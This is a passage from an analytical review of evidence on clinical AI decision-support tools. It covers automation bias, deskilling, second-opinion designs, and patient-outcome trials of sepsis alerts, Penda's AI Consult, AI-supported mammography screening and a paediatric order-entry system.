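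Obermeyer and colleagues had no contact with the maker until they finished their analysis. They were outsiders to the company but not to medicine, since three of the four held posts at Boston hospitals. They also had the software's inputs and scores together with data on how ill the patients later were, a combination that outside researchers rarely get. The maker then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. When the researchers and the maker tried a new target that combined health with cost, the excess illness among Black patients at the same score fell by 84%.

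The hospital was using an outside product, so this case doesn't test co-development. Nurses who ran the programme might have objected to cost as a target if the maker had asked them. But hospitals and academic groups had chosen the same target for their own algorithms, so involving more people from the field might not have helped.

Clinicians are best at noticing errors that conflict with what they know about individual patients. For example, they know that a brain bleed is normally diagnosed after a scan and that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. They are more likely to make an error themselves when it matches the routines of their field, as Duke's clinicians may have done when they kept antibiotic orders in their sepsis model. They can also miss errors that show up only across large groups. A doctor at Oakland could have used the third head-injury model for months without learning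 that it did badly at Mission Bay.

A data scientist can look for errors that differ between groups by routinely comparing the tool's results by site, race, age and route of arrival, without knowing in advance what is wrong. To find a mistake about the target that the whole team shares, the team needs a second measure of what the tool is supposed to achieve, such as the number of chronic illnesses instead of cost. The hospital's own staff could make that comparison, but only if someone on the team doubts the target, and the people who chose it are unlikely to doubt it first.

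## Errors that users catch or miss once a tool is running

Some faults get past everyone who builds and tests a tool. Hospitals then rely on the clinicians who read the tool's output to catch those faults, whoever built it. These clinicians have to accept good advice and reject bad advice without knowing in advance which is which.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They expressed the 370 results in standard deviations to compare them across tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a doctor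 does with most clinical decision support.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Where people did better, the pair beat them by 0.46, but where the AI did better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. One team used the same set-up for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. On the birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI on it. Pairs also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing between options, though their gain over the better partner in creative tasks could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

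Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers and found similar results. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong. The results also varied too much between experiments for the average to predict how well one hospital's tool will work.

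### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. When later ones were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

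Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to ensure that users catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Nobody had to use the advice, but about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

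That gap probably overstates automation bias. The comparison group had correct advice on all six cases, so a doctor in the other group who ignored every planted error would still have had no help on three. A third group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from bad advice and how much from lacking good advice.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. The physicians first answered questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer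 only 31 times.

Physicians kept 23 of 25 right answers when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in its sources, but only 8 of 23 when a source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the citations were not assigned at random, so the errors that came with plausible sources may have been harder to spot anyway. Still, the result gives teams reason to doubt that links to the literature will make a tool safe.

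Harmful changes look rare as a share of all decisions. The physicians in the CORA study changed a right answer to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions, or about 3%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 0.6% of 5,264 observations.

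The pathologists' figure is so low mainly because the model was rarely wrong. It made 120 errors, and by the study's strictest definition, pathologists adopted a wrong answer to the patient's detriment 12 times, or in about one in ten of those errors. The physicians in the CORA study did much worse, though their tasks were different. A hospital that wants to know whether its staff catch errors should therefore count only the cases in which the tool was wrong.

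Almost all of this evidence comes from tests in which the clinicians knew that researchers were watching and no patient was waiting. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis used fixed written cases. One trial in working clinics gave specialists an AI summary of each patient before the visit. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that these specialists' notes were indistinguishable from those of doctors without the summary. This suggests that the specialists did not simply copy the summary, but their notes would have looked the same if they had paid little attention to it.

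### Whether the skill to check fades

Clinicians can catch a tool's errors only while they can still do the task without it. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The rate fell at every centre, though by very different amounts, according to The Hospitalist.

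The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the fall "skill reallocation". They argued that doctors who rely on AI to find growths may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They thought this would become unsafe only if hospitals let the unaided skill lapse, so they recommended regular practice with the AI switched off. But the Polish doctors found fewer adenomas, so any shift in effort did not make up for the loss on that measure. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field needed proper trials.

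A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while they had the AI, then fell back to 36.3%. That final rate was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors. The results are precise enough to make a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely for this outcome. But the trial included few doctors, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Loss of skill remains a reasonable worry,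 and a hospital can check for it by comparing its doctors' results with and without the tool.

### A system that gives first or second opinions

If reviewing a finished answer works poorly, a better design might help. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although the model did well alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused the same written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for joint work. They did not retrain the model, but used a long prompt to instruct it to analyse each case independently, compare its conclusions with the clinician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and invite discussion.

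In the trial, 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six cases in an hour. They were randomly assigned to give their own analysis either before or after seeing the AI's. Two doctors graded each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source.

Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Before seeing it, the second group used ordinary resources such as a web search and scored 75%, which served as the baseline. The AI alone scored 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%, which is close to the median). The difference between the two groups could have been chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. After the second group saw it, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

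The second-opinion design also had a fault its makers hadn't expected. Physicians pasted in the case together with their own answers, and the prompt told the model to finish its analysis before considering those answers, but it did not reliably do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list in 48% of cases when the input included them and 3% when it didn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Doctors were therefore partly getting their own answers back, and would naturally have taken the agreement as confirmation.

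Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the 2024 trial to the collaborative design, but participants' greater experience with generative AI could explain some of the gain. The two trials took place about a year apart, and 32% of participants in the earlier one had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The research team included many physicians, but the paper traces the design to research on judgement and teamwork and does not describe design sessions with future users. The trial therefore shows what careful developers can do with a prompt, but not whether future users would have improved it.

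### Tools that clinicians helped to shape

AICare is a better test of co-development because senior kidney specialists and obstetricians in China shaped it through six years of pilots. It estimates the risk that a dialysis patient will die within a year or that a woman carrying more than one baby will give birth early. The clinicians rejected a single risk score because it didn't show how the illness had developed. So the engineers switched to a model that could show the risk over time and the test results that influenced it, and added a short summary written by a language model.

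In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked 16 clinicians to each assess five cases with AICare and five from a plain record of the same data. They included some cases that the model got wrong. Participants found the work less demanding with AICare and felt more confident. The researchers could compare accuracy only for eight clinicians at one hospital, who were right in 29 of 40 cases (72.5%) with the tool and 25 of 40 (62.5%) without it. This difference could easily be chance.

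The averages may hide opposite effects for senior and junior clinicians. Seniors rose from 56% to 80%, while juniors fell from 73% to 60%. Screen recordings showed that seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as juniors. Seniors also took slightly longer with the tool than without it, while juniors took about a third less time. This is consistent with seniors questioning the model and juniors relying on it, but each comparison includes only three juniors. The split by experience is also unclear, because the paper defines juniors as having up to five years' experience but lists only one such person among the eight participants.

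Clinicians advised on AICare for six years, but several participants in Zhu and colleagues' study still called its main chart messy or overwhelming, and a chief physician dismissed its written advice as "boilerplate". The study compared AICare with a plain record, so it can't show whether an outside team would have done worse.

The tool in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) relies less on the reviewer. A language model drafts a report on how well a patient with a long-term illness is following treatment, and labels the case urgent, in need of attention or stable. If the patient has missed a critical check, such as daily blood pressure readings for someone with hypertension, a fixed rule labels the case urgent, whatever label the model gave. The physician reads the draft on one page, with each chart beside the text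 it supports, and must approve it before it goes to the patient.

Three physicians reviewed 24 reports. They changed about 8% of the text, raised one minor concern and rated the drafts about as good as their own. They didn't feel the tool saved time, because they were responsible for the reports and read them in full. Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox", though it could also mean that the review was working. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the study doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have caught. The fixed rule for omissions works even when the reader is tired, but it covers only the omissions that somebody thought to list.

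### What makes an error easier to catch

Clinicians who record a judgement before seeing the tool's advice can compare the two, and the hospital can count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. The evidence that answering first helps clinicians resist wrong advice is weaker than the practice's popularity suggests. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's advice first did at least as well as those who answered first. But the AI in that trial was usually right, so relying on it helped. Answering first might work better in a trial with deliberate AI errors.

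Any careful developer can add this step without consulting users. The developer can also prevent the echo by sending the model only the case, saving its answer, and giving it the clinician's opinion in a separate request. But the developer needs users to say whether the step fits into their routine. A nurse with 30 patients won't write down a prediction for each one, but a radiologist who already dictates a report easily could.

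Visible evidence helps only if the reader can check it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to a machine more as its output gets harder to verify. Explanations have a mixed record. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what had influenced the model did not remove the effect. Written reasoning is easier for physicians to challenge than a highlighted patch on a scan, and in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* it helped them find and correct the model's mistakes in radiology cases.

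Before displaying a citation, a developer can test whether it supports the answer, which would have removed some of the misleading citations in the CORA study. Users know better than developers which evidence they have time to check. AICare's engineers would probably have kept the single score if the clinicians had not objected.

Interruptions work best when they are rare and appear on the cases where the tool is most likely to be wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 physicians trained in AI and six cases. ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard tests, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, with the light based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians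 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

No clinician has to help design a warning of this kind, though somebody must decide how low a rating turns the light red. It may work less well outside the experiment, because other models can probably spot an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one that language models tend to share. Users' input matters more in deciding when to show the warning, as Penda found when it had to work out when during a visit its own coloured alerts should appear.

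Clinicians also need time to check. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. AICare's senior users spent their extra seconds checking. A developer can make each check faster, but only the hospital can schedule time for it. A manager who buys a tool to shorten visits may remove the time clinicians need for a useful review.

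### When the model is better than its reviewer

All of these designs depend on a person's review improving the result, which becomes doubtful once a model is more accurate than the person. The table shows the share of correct answers, or the average score in the study by Everett and colleagues. The figure for CORA alone comes from adding up the decisions that Chanda and colleagues report.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
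|---|---|---|---|
| Bird images, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Fake hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Skin disease questions, Chanda and colleagues | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |
| Written diagnostic cases, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 87% | 82% or 85% |
| Risk of death on dialysis, Zhu and colleagues | 62.5% | 80% | 72.5% |

In every row where the AI did better than people, people working with the AI scored between the two. Their gap from the AI alone could be due to chance in the diagnostic cases, and the dialysis figures rest on ten patients. But both meta-analyses found the same pattern, and the CORA study shows how it arises. Its physicians kept 31 right answers that CORA would have got wrong. They also rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and 6 times they changed a right answer to a wrong one although CORA had agreed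 with them. Their review therefore prevented 31 errors and added 67, so copying CORA's answers would have led to 36 fewer errors.

Rejecting good advice was the more common mistake, so a design that only makes clinicians more suspicious could lower accuracy further. At first, Penda's clinicians also left many valid alerts unresolved.

Defenders of human review can cite the same figures. The physician and CORA were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions. A reviewer who always knew which of them to believe would have reached 94% accuracy, well above CORA's 87.5%, so the physicians still had knowledge that the tool lacked. But it is hard to identify the cases where that knowledge applies. As models improve, there will be fewer such cases, and asking a doctor to approve every answer will become harder to justify for tasks like these.

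The written cases also favour the AI because somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. On a ward, a clinician may know that a blood sample was contaminated or that the patient gave a different story an hour ago, and a model can't allow for facts that nobody has entered. The severity of errors matters too, since a model could be right more often than doctors and still make a few dangerous mistakes that any doctor would notice. An expert commenting on the colonoscopy study for the Science Media Centre pointed out that a biased system left unsupervised could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

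A sensible compromise is to divide the work between people and the tool instead of having a person review everything. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that divided the work to some extent came closer to beating the better of the person or the AI working alone, or did beat it, though the analysis can't show that the division was the cause. A hospital could let a proven model handle routine cases, send doctors the types of cases on which it has performed poorly, and have them check a random sample of the rest. A developer can work out much of that split from past errors, but clinicians are needed to identify cases where the patient record leaves out something important, because tests that use only the record won't find them.

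## Whether patients do better

A tool can improve clinicians' notes and decisions without making their patients healthier. Many patients recover whatever treatment they get, and some never take the medicine that a clinician rightly prescribed. Researchers can find out whether a tool helps patients only by tracking patients' health, which few studies of AI tools do.

One exception is the randomised trial of Penda Health's AI Consult. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with the tool and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level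 care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events. The physicians, research assistants and patients did not know which clinical officers had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which includes no effect.

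### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The tool looks slightly worse than no tool in the raw counts, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but better after adjustment. Both versions have reached the public. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw percentages. An NPR story, Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

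The reversal probably comes from how the two groups' patients were spread across the clinics. The researchers randomised clinical officers, who differ in how many patients they see and where. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the group treated with the tool and 401 in the group treated without it, while the Pipeline clinic had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, for example because their patients are sicker, the group with more patients from those clinics will look worse.

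Suppose there are only two clinics, and the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both. At the first, treatment fails for 4% of patients without the tool and 3% with it. At the second, the rates are 1% and 0.75%. The tool's group has 1,000 patients from the first clinic and 400 from the second, while the comparison group has 400 from the first and 1,000 from the second. The tool's group then has 33 failures among 1,400 patients, or 2.4%, and the comparison group has 26, or 1.9%. The tool looks harmful overall, although it helped at both clinics. Comparing patients within each clinic avoids this mistake.

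Agweyu and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, so this explanation is an inference. It fits their finding that the estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the clinics may differ more than these estimates suggest. The adjusted result is fairer, but it is imprecise because each group had only about 100 failures. The researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

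### Good alerts that clinicians only half followed

The clinical officers' records did improve. The physicians graded 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the tool. However, the software lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may be text the model generated.

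The trial found much less change in what clinicians did about particular conditions. They prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever when they had the tool and 79% when they didn't. They newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults with the tool and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was significant. Antibiotics cost 15 cents less per patient with the tool, which was more than the 4 cents per patient spent on using the model. But the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, and the 4 cents leaves out the work of building and supporting the tool.

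The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 494 definitely safe and appropriate, 424 mostly so (92% together), and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Yet they found the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases and ignored it altogether in 232, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed some or all of it.

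These figures suggest that much of the tool's possible benefit was lost between the alert and the treatment. In Penda's earlier study, coaching clinicians had reduced unresolved alerts, but the trial added no incentives to use the tool because the researchers wanted to see its effect in routine care. It is unclear whether more coaching would have helped patients. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, told the University of Birmingham that many primary care patients have conditions that go away on their own, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

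The trial was also too small to find a modest benefit. Its planners calculated the sample size needed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, which would be a very large effect for on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, another of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda's usual care was already good for the region, and clinicians in the comparison group could have learned from colleagues who had the tool. Both would have narrowed the gap between the groups. The safest conclusion is that AI Consult did not have a large effect on patients within two weeks. The comparison group had no tool, so the trial doesn't show how one built without Penda's clinicians would have done.

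### Sepsis alerts and deaths

Deaths are rare in primary care but common in sepsis, so a sepsis alert's effect on deaths should be easier to detect. Lower death rates have been reported with two sepsis systems that hospitals helped to build, though neither result comes from a randomised trial.

The larger study followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at the five hospitals that used TREWS, the alert from Johns Hopkins and Bayesian Health. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for differences between patients. That is a relative reduction of 18.7%. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a difference of 4.5 points among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk.

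Because TREWS monitored all the patients in this comparison, it doesn't show how many would have died without the system. The patients whose alerts went unconfirmed may have had less typical symptoms, which make sepsis harder to treat as well as harder to recognise. They may also have come in when the ward was overloaded, which would have slowed all their care. The researchers could adjust for illnesses and test results, but hardly for how busy or attentive a doctor was.

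*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 commentary, compares TREWS with Epic's first sepsis model and calls clinical co-design a major contributing factor in TREWS's better results. It acknowledges that the two also differed in their training data, their definition of the target, where hospitals used them and how much support they got. The commentary gives these differences too little weight, since any one of them could explain the better results.

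Researchers at the University of California San Diego built the second system, COMPOSER, and put it into their own two emergency departments. It sends alerts to nurses, because an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and may not open the right chart in time. When a patient's data differ too much from the cases it was trained on, it labels the case "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction, which reduces false alarms. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month, and in more than half of the responses, the nurse promised to notify a doctor immediately.

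Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the launch of the model, COMPOSER, with 1,152 from the five months after it. They report that the death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5) than it would have been without COMPOSER, or 22 fewer deaths. Staff also completed the recommended set of treatment steps in 53% of cases instead of 48%.

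The actual death rate fell by less than half that much, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the 1.9 points comes from a statistical forecast that deaths would have risen to 11.4% without the tool. The forecast allowed for the season, the patients' other illnesses and longer trends, so it may well be better than a simple comparison with the past. But the raw fall amounts to about nine lives and could easily be chance, so the result depends heavily on the forecast. Both emergency departments started using COMPOSER, which left no other department to check the forecast against. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two.

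An alert can also change who counts as a sepsis patient. The study used Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection, and researchers usually identify suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If COMPOSER led doctors to order these for milder cases, the death rate among "sepsis patients" would fall even if the alert saved no one. The departments recorded about 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it. Winter or a busier department could explain that rise, and the patients were about as ill on average as before, but the study can't rule out some such effect.

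### A simple rule in a randomised trial

The SCREEN trial tested a much simpler alert in five Saudi Arabian hospitals. The alert used a published rule with no machine learning, and fired when a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours. At first it ran on every ward but was hidden from staff. The researchers then made it visible to nurses and doctors on one group of wards after another, in random order, until staff on every ward could see it.

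Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* summarises the results for 60,055 admissions between 2019 and 2021. When staff could see the sepsis alert, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% when they couldn't. But after adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with the visible alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%), or about one death avoided for every 206 admissions.

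The raw and adjusted figures conflict here for a different reason than in Kenya. Every ward moved from silent to visible alerts, so the visible period came later on average and overlapped more with the COVID-19 pandemic. When the alerts were visible, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% when they were silent. The adjusted analysis rightly accounts for calendar period, but the whole estimated benefit depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect of the alerts from that of the pandemic.

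Some patients may also have been harmed. With the alert, more patients started kidney dialysis or similar treatment (4.5% against 3.6%), more had a cardiac arrest or another emergency that brought the resuscitation team, and slightly more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. These differences remained after adjustment. Flagged patients were twice as likely to get fluids within 12 hours and more likely to get new antibiotics, so overtreatment is a plausible cause. But fewer patients acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics, the opposite of what antibiotic overuse would produce.

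The relative reductions in deaths are close, at 15% for the simple rule, 17% for COMPOSER and 19% for TREWS. The studies differed in patients and design, so these figures can't be used to rank the tools. Still, if a three-sign rule can do about as well as a system that a university spent years on, much of the benefit may come from making a nurse or doctor look at the patient again. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies covering many kinds of alert system, also found a 19% lower risk of death.

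Most machine-learning alerts have no outcome results. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies, only three of which measured the effect on care rather than accuracy alone. Two were the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER. The third was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. Faster antibiotics are a reasonable sign of better care, but they don't show that fewer patients died.

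### A purchased product in Swedish breast screening

The most rigorous evidence on patient outcomes that favours an AI tool concerns a product supplied by an outside company. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard or to reading with Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious spots. In the Transpara group, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

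*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. These are often aggressive, so a good screening programme has few of them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

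The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The upper limit was 18%, so they narrowly succeeded. They did not show that AI lowered the rate, since the difference between 82 cancers with AI and 93 without it could be chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". That is true of the women in the trial, but the statistics can't support it for screening in general. The case for the product is that it did at least about as well on interval cancers while cutting the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

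The software also raised sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% without increasing false alarms, but higher sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that patients do better. These percentages correspond to about 338 cancers found by screening with AI and 262 without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may have been cancers that the next screening would have found, and finding those early could be valuable. Some may have been so slow that they would never have caused trouble, in which case the women got treatment they didn't need. Sensitivity rises in both cases. Longer follow-up could distinguish them, and a study of deaths from breast cancer would need many more years.

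The Swedish radiologists used Transpara but did not build it, so the trial shows that an outside tool can do well in a large public programme. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Lund University that starting takes little more than connecting the software to existing computer systems. Reading mammograms suits such a product unusually well because the images look similar everywhere, radiologists were already examining every one, and the tool required no new rules about which nurse should call which doctor.

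The company and the region had some contact before the trial, however. In Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, a team that included a ScreenPoint employee ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women from southern Sweden who later had interval cancers. The local radiologists therefore knew a good deal about what such software would find in their own patients before they tried it on 53,000 women. Somebody also had to decide that a score of 10 would bring in a second radiologist, and the trial tested this rule together with the software.

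A programme that buys Transpara now will get a newer version than the one used in the MASAI trial, version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. The newer version is probably at least as good in practice, although the trial didn't test it.

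### One ordering system in two children's hospitals

Evidence about the same product in two hospitals is rare, and the best-known case predates modern AI. In the early 2000s, children's hospitals in Pittsburgh and Seattle installed the same commercial system for entering doctors' orders by computer. Such systems are meant to prevent medication errors. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) names the supplier as Cerner and dates Pittsburgh's installation to October 2002.

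Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, studied children transferred to Pittsburgh from other hospitals for specialised care. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) to 6.57% (36 of 548) after the system was introduced, though the researchers had expected to find that it saved lives. After adjustment, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no such rise in Seattle's intensive care unit.

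| | Pittsburgh | Seattle |
|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 admissions to intensive care, 284 of them transferred |
| Months before and after installation | 13 and 5 | 13 and 13 |
| Deaths before and after, all patients studied | 2.80% and 6.57% | 4.22% and 3.46% |
| Deaths before and after, transferred children | 2.80% and 6.57% | 9.6% and 6.29% |
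| Entering orders | Up to 20 clicks for a child coming into intensive care | Standard sets of orders, to save time |
| Drugs in an emergency | Only through the computer | A route outside the computer remained |

Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, described the delays in the trade article *Study* (2006). A written order had taken seconds, but the new system needed 10 to 20 clicks. The doctor could not enter a second order while the pharmacist was working on the first, even if the child suddenly got worse. Nurses, who used to take drugs from a cabinet near the bed, had to wait for the computer. 2 Minute Medicine's *Computerized order entry system associated with increased pediatric mortality* adds that doctors could no longer enter orders before a child arrived, and that the hospital had moved all medicines to the pharmacy.

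Pittsburgh installed computerized order entry throughout the hospital in six days. Seattle installed it later, and its leaders first met Pittsburgh's to work out what had gone wrong, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (2011). They then prepared the standard orders, kept another way to get drugs in an emergency, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face.

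### The dispute over the cause

Carcillo put much of the blame on the product. He said its makers had designed it for general wards, and he doubted that such a system could work for children who need many drugs quickly. Seattle's intensive care unit used the same system without a rise in deaths, which is evidence against that doubt. Del Beccaro and colleagues credited Seattle's result to careful design, installation and support. In their reply to the Pittsburgh study, *Lessons From "Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation..."*, Sittig, Ash and colleagues (2006) pointed to shortcomings in both the installation and the computer systems.

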